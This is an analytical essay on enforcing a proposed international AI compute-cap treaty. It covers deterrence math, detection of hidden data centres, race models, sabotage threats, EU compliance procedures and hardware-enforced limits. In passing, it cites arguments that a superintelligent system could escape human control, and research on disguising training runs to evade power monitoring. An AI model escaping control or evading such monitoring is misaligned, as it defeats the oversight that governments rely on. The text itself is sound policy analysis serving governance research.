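If training became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²² FLOP would match a run made at the 10²⁴ limit when the agreement began after a little more than four years. At sixfold a year, this would take about two and a half years. Runs below 10²² need no approval, and 16 undeclared H100s can do that much training in about a week. Unless the parties had lowered the thresholds by then, a small company could lawfully train the kind of model they had meant to ban, without anyone knowing. The draft's restrictions on research are supposed to prevent this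 by slowing the improvements, but governments would struggle to check what a few researchers were doing with ordinary computers.

The head of the draft's technical body could lower the cap immediately in an urgent case, but only for thirty days. The higher cap would then return unless the United States and China both agreed to keep the lower one. Drafters could reverse this default, as the Security Council did for its vote on Iran, by making the cap fall every year unless both governments agreed to hold it. Each reduction would need to be announced well in advance, because a sudden one could put a lawful run in breach halfway through.

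### Accidents as a cover for cheating

An enforcement theorist would accept most of these examples but doubt that these are the breaches that matter. The engineers who plan a training run would usually understand the definitions better than the diplomats who wrote them. A company that could train a stronger model by dividing a run into smaller ones would have a strong reason to do so and little reason to ask whether it was allowed. The Nixon administration's trade lawyers showed similar ingenuity with Japanese steel, and the rewards for finding a gap in a compute cap could be much greater.

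A state can also disguise a deliberate breach as a company's. A government that wanted a more powerful model could leave its AI regulator short of staff, ignore a company's large purchase of electricity and express surprise when another country discovered the training run. It might then fine the company and let its own military use the model. Outsiders would see much the same events, at least at first, if the government had tried to stop the company and failed.

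What the government does next is better evidence. If the run was a mistake, the government should be willing to stop it, admit inspectors and accept a clearer rule, since it would lose nothing it was entitled to keep. A government could hardly refuse to cooperate with inspectors by accident, and Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can make refusal a separate violation, which other states can treat as a sign of a more serious one.

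The parties could also require a government to give up any model it trained in breach of the agreement, even if the breach was accidental. This would take away what a cheat had gained without depriving an innocent government of anything it was entitled to have. It would also avoid a long argument about intent, but it would be hard to enforce. Someone could keep a secret copy of the model, and the researchers would remember what they had learned from training it.

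The table below sorts the main duties by the most likely cause of a breach. The causes are judgements about what usually happens, and evidence of concealment would justify a tougher response to a breach of any duty.

| Duty | Likely cause of a breach | Suitable first response |
|---|---|---|
| Stay under the compute cap: small excess | Disputed counting or a repeated part of a run | Pause the run, hear the explanation and clarify the rule |
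| Stay under the compute cap: large excess | A decision by a company, perhaps with its government's approval | Stop the run, secure the model and inspect; penalise the state if it resists |
| Count post-training and distillation correctly | Ambiguity, either honest or exploited | Issue a ruling that binds all parties from then on |
| Declare small groups of chips | Ignorance or weak administration | Allow late declarations and help with record-keeping |
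| Declare large data centres | Intent | Inspect at once and prepare penalties |
| Move chips into declared facilities on time | Delay | Grant a short extension, with inspections in the meantime |
| Admit inspectors | Intent | Treat refusal as a separate breach and begin penalties |
| Report serious incidents | A company's failure to notice or escalate them, or concealment | Improve monitoring in the first case; penalise the company or state in the second |
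| Keep AI agents within authorised systems | Carelessness by a company | Suspend the activity, investigate independently and fine the company under national law |
| License developers properly | An inexperienced regulator, or political favour towards a company | Train the regulator and let outside experts review its decisions |
| Keep the cap up to date | Technical progress combined with a veto | Lower the cap on a fixed schedule |

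## Whether any penalty can outweigh the gain from racing ahead

A government that trains a model at a hundred times an agreed cap, in an undisclosed building, is breaking the agreement deliberately, not because it misread a definition. To deter such a breach, the other parties must make the government expect to lose more than it gains. The enforcement view's basic condition for deterrence assumes that the other parties discover a breach after one period, but a hidden AI project might go undetected for much longer.

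### The cost of late discovery

Suppose that a violator gains G in every period until the others discover the breach, which takes them k periods. From then on it loses L in every period, permanently. With a discount factor of d, its gains are worth G(1 + d + ... + dᵏ⁻¹) today, which equals G(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d). Its losses start k periods later and are worth dᵏL/(1 − d). The two totals have the same denominator, so cheating does not pay if

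G(1 − dᵏ) ≤ dᵏL

The table gives the largest gain per period that a permanent penalty can deter, first for the discount factor that Downs and colleagues used and then for a more patient government.

| Periods before discovery | d = 0.95 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19L | 99L |
| 3 | 6.0L | 32.7L |
| 6 | 2.8L | 16.1L |
| 12 | 1.2L | 7.8L |
| 24 | 0.4L | 3.7L |

A delayed penalty helps the violator, which collects the gain for longer and bears the losses later. If each period is a month, a government with a discount factor of 0.95 values a benefit a year away at little more than half the same benefit today. A government might well be that impatient if it thought the next year or two of AI development would settle its place in the world.

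The formula also assumes that the other parties can still impose L once they discover the violation. By then, the violator might have a decisive lead, an advantage so large that its rivals could no longer resist it. It could ignore their sanctions or force its rivals to lift them. L would then be zero, and the condition would fail for any positive gain. A harsher penalty in the treaty would not help, because nobody could impose it.

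A government planning to cheat could not be sure of gaining a decisive lead. Suppose that such a lead is worth 100 to it and that the penalty for a failed attempt is 20. It gains on average by cheating if its chance of success is above about 17 per cent. Doubling the penalty to 40 raises that threshold only to about 29 per cent. When the possible gain is this large, lowering the chance of success deters cheating more than raising the penalty does.

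People disagree about whether AI could give anyone a decisive lead. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. People who expect AI to be different usually argue that it will speed up its own development, so that a lead of months grows instead of shrinking. By Epoch AI's estimates, the American lead over China had not grown this way as of January 2026.

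### Declared and hidden data centres

How long discovery takes depends mostly on whether inspectors know where the chips are. At a declared site, it could be very quick. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether a power meter, with no access to the chips, can spot a training run disguised as the ordinary use of finished models. When the training runs were long, the test caught most of them within a day, though the best method of evasion still escaped about one time in seven. The results cover training in which the chips work in step, so a violator might look for another way to train.

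Hidden sites are a much harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and concluded that searching for secret facilities would be the first to fail as dangerous models came to need fewer chips. Data centres are recognisable from satellites largely by their cooling equipment. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. The equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that on the roof of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

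The next table combines their findings with the earlier estimate of an H100's speed. It covers a training run at the 10²⁴ cap that Scher and colleagues propose and one a hundred times larger.

| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 79 years | Very low from outside |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Low |
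| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months | High, unless the owner conceals it |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Very high, though concealment is possible |

The sites that are easiest to hide can exceed the cap, but they are too slow to train a model far ahead of everyone else's. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would hardly give its owner a decisive lead, since developers had already exceeded that figure by 2025. This limit on small sites will not last. More efficient training would let them do more each year, and a state could also link several of them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such distributed training could let many modest data centres work as one.

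For this reason, among others, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each new one from the factory to a monitored site. If that worked, governments would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, though that search would be large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They think researchers could trace many of the rest with further work, but around a million would remain unaccounted for. Most of those are probably in ordinary commercial use, but nobody can yet rule out that some are in a secret project.

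Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how long it would take to find a concealed site, so drafters have no reliable figure for k. Past covert weapons programmes lasted for years, but a large AI project would need many engineers, and one of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying the methods closest to being ready, but they cannot say how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

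Technical verification methods need more time. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford study that deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, found that states could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought most methods still needed years of research, but that inspectors with physical access could often make up for missing technology. Restrictions on research are harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate methods for doing so, some aimed at covert projects.

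Even reliable detection can come too late. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, a computer scientist at Western University in Canada, writes that a system provides "information, not a warning" if it finds a banned training run only after the run has finished and someone has copied the model. He recommends checks during training.

### Monitoring that reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a strong temptation to cheat does not by itself prevent agreements. In their model, one state can build weapons and the other can respond by attacking or by arming too. If the second state could see everything the first did, it would notice cheating at once and respond just as fast as it would have with no agreement, so the first state would gain nothing by signing and then cheating. A deal would save both states the cost of an arms race, so it would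 be possible however great the temptation.

Near-perfect monitoring is the best answer to the problem of the decisive lead, because it limits a violator to the head start it would have had in an open race. But this argument assumes that keeping the agreement doesn't weaken a state's ability to respond. A government that had broken up its chip clusters and lost its researchers to other work would be slow to re-enter the race. The parties could keep their monitored clusters intact, but then a violator's cluster would also be ready for use.

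In Coe and Vaynman's theory, the obstacle is that inspections also reveal military secrets. Suppose that a state will cheat unless inspectors have at least a 70 per cent chance of catching it, but that inspections with more than a 60 per cent chance would reveal so much that its rival would do better to attack. No level of inspection would then satisfy both governments. If better-designed inspections raised the second figure to 80 per cent, any chance of detection between 70 and 80 per cent would work.

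Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off between inspection and security in several arms races. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman argue that the naval treaties of that period succeeded because spies could count large warships, so inspectors weren't needed. Japan built cruisers that exceeded the treaty weight limit, which suggests that the two overrate what spies could see. Governments that dislike a deal for other reasons may also cite the risk of espionage as an excuse, so it is hard to tell from diplomatic records how much the trade-off mattered.

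Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), extended the theory to 24 military technologies. They expect agreements to fail when outsiders cannot tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the technology is built into much of the economy and armed forces. They call this combination a "dead zone" and place AI in it. But their forecast is about limits on military AI. A compute cap would avoid the first of these two problems, because it would apply to every large training run whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to work out which runs were military.

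Daley points out that the same computing cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and military programmes. By checking a single training run, inspectors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. As analysis improves, a rival can infer more from the same records, including those it stored years earlier. Daley wants monitoring equipment that reveals only whether a run complied and lets the inspected state check what was disclosed. He admits that nobody knows whether such equipment would work against a determined government.

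States also have to agree on how much uncertainty they can accept, and engineers cannot decide that for them. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They disagreed about other things too, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that would have required inspectors.

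### What race models assume

So far we have assumed that a state will race if it can do so without being punished. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

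A safe victory is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 minus its enmity, which runs from 0 to 1. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader takes too much care, the other team can overtake it by taking less, but will do so only if it prefers winning recklessly to letting the leader win. The leader can therefore take a level of care up to its lead divided by the enmity without being overtaken. With an enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. With an enmity of 1, the chance is 80 per cent, and with an enmity of 0.2, the leader can take full care.

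Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and greater enmity can each increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also increases when teams know how they compare. Without that information, they have to choose a level of care that suits an average race, but two teams that know they are close will each cut safety to get ahead.

This matters for agreements weaker than a cap, such as one Daley considers in which both countries keep developing AI but declare their large training runs, so that neither is taken by surprise. In the model, telling close rivals how close they are could make both more reckless. A cap is different because inspectors would show each government that the other is not racing. The model doesn't include this option, since its teams can slow down but cannot agree to stop. It also assumes that whoever builds the first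 AI gains enormously.

People do race in simulations of such situations. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing games in which races broke out between companies, between government-backed companies and between states. The players knew the games were about AI competition, which may have encouraged them to compete.

### When each side would rather hold back

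Belief that racing risks a shared catastrophe can change the payoffs states expect. In the compute-cap game, each state did better by cheating whatever the other did. Suppose that whenever at least one state races, there is a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. The expected payoffs of 4, 2 and 1 then fall by 40 per cent, while the 3 for joint restraint stays the same.

| | B keeps to the cap | B exceeds it |
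|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the cap** | 3, 3 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **A exceeds it** | 2.4, 0.6 | 1.2, 1.2 |

If B keeps to the cap, A now does better by keeping to it too, so no penalty is needed. But if B races, A still prefers to race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, and both states prefer the one in which neither races.

With these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If the risk of catastrophe were 30 per cent, A would have to be 78 per cent sure that B would hold back, and if the risk were below 25 per cent, A would cheat even if it were certain that B would not. A state that fears AI less therefore needs stronger evidence that its rival will hold back. Both states must also consider the risk high enough. If A puts it at 40 per cent and B puts it at 10, B still gains by cheating, and once A realises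 this, it will race as well.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this kind. A state has a strategic reason to race only if superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage, and they think such a powerful system would also be the kind most likely to start a war or escape control. Their example is a state that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control. In the game above, that risk would outweigh the gain from racing only if the government scored catastrophe below −6, which is plausible for an event that might kill everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models two states that can race or pause, and finds that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium.

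*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the opposite, that the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to race. A nuclear power that waits can expect to survive, because its ability to strike back deters an attack, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait. In the paper's model of the AI race, however, a state that waits does nothing to reduce the danger, because its rival goes ahead anyway. The harm from a disaster therefore counts equally against racing and waiting, and cancels out.

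The two results are more compatible than they seem. The cancellation happens in the right-hand column of the table, where B races whatever A does. In the left-hand column, A's restraint prevents the danger. A terrible shared risk therefore gives states a reason to cooperate only if they believe others will match their restraint, and monitoring could give them that belief.

A danger that falls only on those who develop AI unsafely can have a similar effect. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which each player has an expected payoff of 59 if both always develop AI safely. If both always develop it unsafely, each expects 68 multiplied by its chance of avoiding disaster, so both do better under mutual safety once the risk exceeds about 13 per cent. The unsafe choice still gives a higher payoff in every round, and, as the title indicates,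 falling behind made players more likely to choose it.

### Signs of racing and restraint in 2026

The actions of governments and companies are some evidence of whether they think a small lead in AI would be decisive. The American government's AI plan, published in July 2025, is titled "Winning the Race". But if Washington believed a few months' lead would decide the future, it would be unlikely to let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to China, and if Beijing believed the same, it would be unlikely to restrict purchases of the chip. Both decisions look more like ordinary economic rivalry, in which Washington wants sales and Beijing wants its own chip industry.

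If so, each government may currently expect to gain less from cheating than in the theory's worst case, and a moderate penalty could deter more than the formula suggests. The same evidence implies that neither government yet fears a catastrophe enough to give up much for an agreement. The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November came with no published limits on training and no inspections. The governments' views could also change quickly if AI began to make a visible military difference.

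Some developers describe a trust dilemma almost exactly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer slower progress, but that foreign rivals were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also thought a somewhat slower pace would be better. Such statements are easy to make, and executives have reason to appear responsible. OpenAI's poorly guarded cybersecurity tests are consistent with haste, but also with simple carelessness. The companies' September accord has no provision for any of them to slow down.

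### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

If a penalty after the event would come too late, states could threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no great power would let a rival gain control of the world through AI, and that each can already prevent it. A state could begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb it. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

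States can threaten sabotage without a treaty, although the draft by Scher and colleagues would authorise similar action under one. The threat discourages cheating by lowering the violator's chance of success. In the earlier example, a state cheated if its chance of gaining a decisive lead was above one in six. If that chance would be 50 per cent without sabotage, and saboteurs could stop four attempts in five, it would fall to 10 per cent and the state would do better to comply.

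Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who study AI policy, replied in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually and no one can say which training run would cross the line. Sabotage might also just delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. Another critic, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, argues that governments cannot see one another's progress well enough, so they might miss the project that mattered or attack a harmless one.

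Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that misunderstandings are dangerous, and recommend that states build data centres away from cities and make clear in advance what they would attack. These measures would reduce deaths from a strike, but an attack on the territory of a nuclear power could still lead to a much larger war. A government may not be deterred if it doubts that its rival would take that risk.

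Sabotage also depends on the same intelligence as a treaty, since a state can't attack a data centre it hasn't found. Threatening sabotage makes that intelligence harder to get by agreement because, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspections become less safe for the inspected state if the other side has said it may bomb what they find. A state that expects an attack would have good reason to shut inspectors out, as Iran largely did after the strikes of 2025, and to move its chips into smaller, better hidden buildings.

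## How treaties and AI drafts combine help with penalties

A government threatened with attack has a reason to keep inspectors out, but offering help doesn't give a government that is cheating on purpose a reason to stop. Tallberg thinks the managerial and enforcement schools are wrong to treat their remedies as rivals. He argues that treaties hold best when the parties start with help and explanation and can move on to penalties, an arrangement he calls a "management-enforcement ladder". His main example is the European Union.

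### How the European Union handles breaches

The European Commission, the EU's executive, first tries to prevent breaches. EU funds help poorer regions adapt to new rules, and the Commission gives new members extra time and publishes guidance when a rule confuses governments. In the 1990s it also paid for exchanges between the national officials who apply EU law, so they would understand the rules better and trust one another.

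The Commission learns of most suspected breaches through complaints from citizens, companies and campaign groups. It first talks to the government informally to clear up simple misunderstandings, then sends a formal notice. If the government still does not comply, the Commission sets out its legal case in a "reasoned opinion". It can then go to the EU's Court of Justice, where it wins about 90 per cent of the time. Citizens and companies can also sue a government in its own courts and claim compensation for losses caused by its breach.

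Tallberg gives the number of cases that reached each formal stage between 1978 and 2000:

| Stage | Cases | Share of formal notices |
|---|---|---|
| Formal notice | 15,577 | 100% |
| Reasoned opinion | 5,900 | 38% |
| Referral to the court | 1,737 | 11% |

Fines cannot explain most of this fall, because the Commission did not propose one until 1997. In most cases governments seem to have given way to argument, bad publicity or the prospect of losing in court. Fines mattered more for the few governments that lost and still did not comply. Before the court gained the power to impose fines in 1993, governments had ignored a growing number of judgments, including one that France took eleven years to obey. Between 1997 and 2000 the Commission proposed fines of €6,000 to €264,000 a day in 21 cases. The court had to impose only one, on Greece for dumping waste in Crete.

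The figures probably make the system look more effective than it is. Many of the cases were about governments that had missed the deadline for turning an EU rule into national law, and some of those governments would have passed the law eventually without pressure. The Commission also negotiates, so it may have closed some cases by accepting a compromise.

Tallberg finds both deliberate and unintentional breaches in the EU. Spain resisted air pollution rules based on the German model because upgrading its own system would have been expensive. Finland was late with many laws because the self-governing Åland Islands had to pass their own versions. Once Finland solved this problem, cases against it fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999. Börzel (2009) likewise reports that both states with weak administrations and politically powerful states break EU rules more often than others.

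*Law and Order in the European Union*, which analyses violations from 1978 to 2002, found that neither the managerial nor the enforcement school could explain why some countries committed more violations than others. It concludes that a government's independence from its own parliament also matters. This finding challenges both schools' accounts of why states break rules, but it does not show that combining their remedies fails. If nobody can tell in advance why a state will break a rule, it makes sense to have several remedies available.

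The EU's success also depends on the Commission bringing cases, because governments rarely bring them against each other for fear of retaliation and diplomatic embarrassment. The Commission started more than 800 a year on average, while the World Trade Organization, where only governments can complain, had about 30. Tallberg doubts that governments could easily build this system into other treaties, since most don't want to give international officials so much power.

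### Russia's factories and Canada's exit

In 1995 Russia told the other parties to the Montreal Protocol that it would miss the year-end deadline for stopping CFC production. Its economy had shrunk badly, and its factories lacked the money to convert. The parties supported international aid for Russia, but over its objections they also allowed it to export the chemicals only to a few other former Soviet states. In 1998 a group of donor governments agreed to help pay for closing the factories, and production stopped at the end of 2000.

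Tallberg counts Russia among the persistent cases that the ozone treaty's institutions resolved only by threatening penalties. But the factories closed only after foreign governments had agreed to pay, which suggests that money mattered at least as much. Without the trade limits, though, Russia could have taken the aid and kept selling the chemicals widely. Aid can also be a means of pressure. Tallberg cites research by Kal Raustiala and David Victor on eight areas of environmental regulation, which found that withdrawing assistance was an especially effective sanction.

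The Kyoto Protocol on climate change also combined help with penalties, through a compliance committee with one branch to assist governments and another to penalise them. A country that emitted 100 tonnes more than its limit between 2008 and 2012 would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. Canada had promised to bring its emissions 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. In December 2011 it gave a year's notice that it was leaving, and it left two weeks before the 2008–2012 period ended.

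Canada's environment minister said that staying in the Kyoto Protocol would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. He also complained that the protocol did not limit the emissions of the United States or China, so the penalty was probably not the only reason for leaving. But the penalty was very easy to escape, because it would have applied in a second period that Canada could refuse to join. A government that stayed could also have negotiated an easier target to offset the penalty. EU members had far more to lose by leaving the EU, including free access to one another's markets.

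### From complaint to sanctions in a draft AI agreement

The parties to an AI agreement would need a procedure for suspected breaches that the strongest states would accept and that let the parties tell a mistake from cheating and act before the violator had secured its gain. The draft by Scher and colleagues bases its procedure partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member can complain about another if it suspects a breach or just finds a situation unclear. Later steps go through the executive council, where the United States and China would each have a veto.

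| Step | Time allowed | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A member sends its complaint to the accused government, the council and the head of the technical body | No limit | Nobody |
| The accused government acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours | The accused, by staying silent |
| The accused government explains itself | 5 days from the complaint | The accused, by staying silent |
| The council orders a challenge inspection | No limit | Any council member |
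| Inspectors enter the site | 24 hours from the order | The inspected state, by refusing |
| The council finds a violation and chooses a response | No limit | Any council member |
| A member takes "protective action" by itself | No limit | Nobody, though the council reviews it |

The opening exchange suits honest mistakes, since a government that has miscounted a training run can say so within days. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the other side, the council can ask the technical body for documents and hold closed meetings of experts. If it finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend protective action. These responses range from mild to severe, but the draft doesn't specify which response applies to which breach.

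An inspection could begin quickly, because a government can request one without waiting for the five days to pass. A hidden site with 10,000 H100 chips could pass the cap within days, but a run far above the cap would take months, so inspectors who knew of the site could arrive in time to stop the larger run. In the 24 hours before inspectors enter, other governments may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. This could stop someone from driving away with the chips, but not from erasing records or sending a model out over a network.

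The council would be the main obstacle. If the United States or China accused the other, the council could not order an inspection or find a violation without the accused country's consent. No independent official could bring the case, as the European Commission does in the EU, and no court could decide it.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would create a council of fifteen countries that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and decides most matters by majority vote, so one country could not protect itself with a veto. But neither the United States nor China seems likely to let a majority of other governments send inspectors into its data centres. The two-member council is easier for both to accept, largely because it could do little against either of them. It would be much more effective against a third country that both wanted to stop.

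Drafters could reduce the problem by reversing the question put to a vote, as the Security Council did with snapback, so that an inspection would go ahead unless both governments voted against it. The draft already does something similar for medium-sized training runs, which cannot begin if either an American or a Chinese inspector withholds approval. This rule lets either government stop a suspicious run at a declared site before it starts, but it does not help with runs at hidden sites.

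### When a member acts by itself

A member with credible evidence that a state or company is developing superintelligence, or is about to, may take protective action without the council's permission. Except in an emergency, members should first try sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, a member may sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb it. The attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action.

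Protective action could be fast enough to stop a training run, but the government that takes it decides for itself whether its evidence is good enough. The council reviews the action only afterwards, and the United States or China could veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified. A government that mistook an accident for cheating might therefore bomb a data centre and face no penalty under the agreement.

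Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, and that written limits might prevent some abuses. They also think that an explicit threat would deter better than an unspoken one. This is reasonable for action against weak states. A nuclear power would accept the right to act against others, but its promise not to retaliate could not be relied on after an attack on its own territory.

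### Responses to inconclusive evidence

Most suspicious evidence would probably fall well short of proof, and Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe responses to it. The mildest is a request for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts. Inspectors could then concentrate on the suspect site, for example by checking a larger random sample of its chips. The IAEA often responds to unclear findings by having a plant's nuclear material recounted, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues point out that the delay and expense encourage the inspected side to avoid raising doubts.

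If doubts remained, inspectors could ask to see more. Their equipment would normally reveal only whether a run complied, but the inspected government could let it release more data and, eventually, let foreign inspectors read its code. An innocent government could clear itself this way, though it would give up some secrecy. A government with military work on the same computers might refuse even if it had kept to the cap, so refusing at this stage would be weaker evidence of cheating than refusing to admit inspectors at all.

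In an extreme case, the other parties could demand that the suspect switch off some or all of its AI computers, so that it couldn't finish a run at a declared site while they worked out whether it had cheated. The cost would depend heavily on the number of chips. At the price Baker and colleagues use for renting an H100, $2 an hour, five days without 10,000 chips would cost $2.4 million, while a month without a million chips would cost more than $1.4 billion, before counting the harm to customers. A government might well agree in advance to the smaller pause, especially if a mistaken accuser had to pay compensation.

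Baker and colleagues also suggest imposing part of a penalty when the evidence is uncertain, so that a state cannot gain from a series of doubtful breaches. Suppose each small breach is worth 1 to a state that cheats, and the full penalty is 5. If the other parties act only on conclusive proof, the state gains 10 from ten breaches that nobody can prove. If they impose 30 per cent of the penalty each time, the penalties total 15 and the state loses 5 overall. But a state that went over a limit twice by accident would lose 3, though it had gained nothing. Help with record-keeping would make such accidents rarer, so the parties could use partial penalties more fairly if they also offered help.

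### Chips that verify or enforce rules

All these responses require government decisions, which take time. Aarne and Petrie describe a security processor, sealed in with each AI chip, that could prove how the chip had been used and guarantee how it would behave in future. Scher and colleagues mention a harsher option, left out of their draft, that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. How well such devices worked would depend on who controlled them.

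| What stops the chips | Can it tell error from cheating? | Can it act in time? | Would the strongest states accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either government alone | Only as well as that government can | Yes, at once | Very unlikely, because each could cripple the other's economy |
| Both governments together | Yes, because the accused can explain itself first | No, because the accused can refuse | Probably, but it would deter neither of them |
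| A fixed rule built into every chip | It doesn't need to, because it stops any run at the limit | Yes, before the run exceeds the cap | Perhaps, if both trust the design |

A limit built into chips looks best because nobody has to accuse a government of cheating. A company that had to repeat part of a run after a hardware fault would simply reach the limit and stop. But engineers would first have to turn the limit into software, and they would face the same disputes over what counts as one run. A chip might also apply a poor definition to every lawful user until the parties agreed to change it.

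Each government would also worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving every chip two security processors, one from each side, and locking the chip if they disagree. They also want inspectors to test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a cheat slipped 1,000 faulty devices into production, the test would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. The chance would be above 99 per cent with 5,000 faulty devices, but only about 10 per cent with 100. Sampling would therefore work better against a large secret training run than against the theft of a model, which might take only one faulty device.

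None of these devices is ready, because a determined state could still get around them. Baker and colleagues also recommend caution with any verification device that can enforce rules as well, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each use. That would protect a country from a rival switching off its chips, but if the accused country were one of those parties, it could again block its own punishment.

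### Penalties that a state can escape by leaving

The draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent an exit like Canada's. It contains the withdrawal clause usual in arms control treaties, but a member must give twelve months' notice and, during that year, surrender its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. The other members could still take protective action against it after it left. The drafters acknowledge that these conditions go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties.

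The clause would remove any gain from leaving only if the departing state handed over its chips, and a government that left because it wanted to race would be the least likely to do so. The other states would then have to impose sanctions or use force, as they would without the clause. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to sign an agreement that required it to dismantle a major industry before it could leave.

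Finke proposes four months' notice because of a different danger, which is that a country outside the agreement could acquire enough chips to train at the limit and start building a data centre for them. The members would want to be free to respond before the data centre was finished, which could be within four months. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites required longer notice. He adds that a state is more likely to cheat if the agreement leaves it too little freedom, which is an argument against a very long notice period.

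Four months' notice might be too short to protect the remaining members from a member that leaves, unless they have kept their monitored clusters intact. If they have dismantled them, they might not be able to rebuild in time. Finke reports that even the fastest planned one-gigawatt data centre, the scale of the largest new sites, would take twelve months to build. The right notice period therefore depends partly on whether the agreement has members keep or dismantle their existing data centres.

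A determined state may not respect the notice period. In 1993 North Korea gave the three months' notice that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it claimed it had only that one day left to wait. As Finke notes, the United Nations does not recognise this withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could at least require the full notice period to restart if a state suspends its withdrawal.

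Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that leaves a treaty is still responsible for breaches it has already committed, but the other parties need a way to enforce that responsibility. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. Canada could avoid its Kyoto penalty by refusing to join the period in which it would have applied, whereas a state that left an AI agreement could not easily take back a data centre on foreign soil. However, the host government would have to be willing to defy a great power, and the United States and China would probably keep their most valuable data centres at home.
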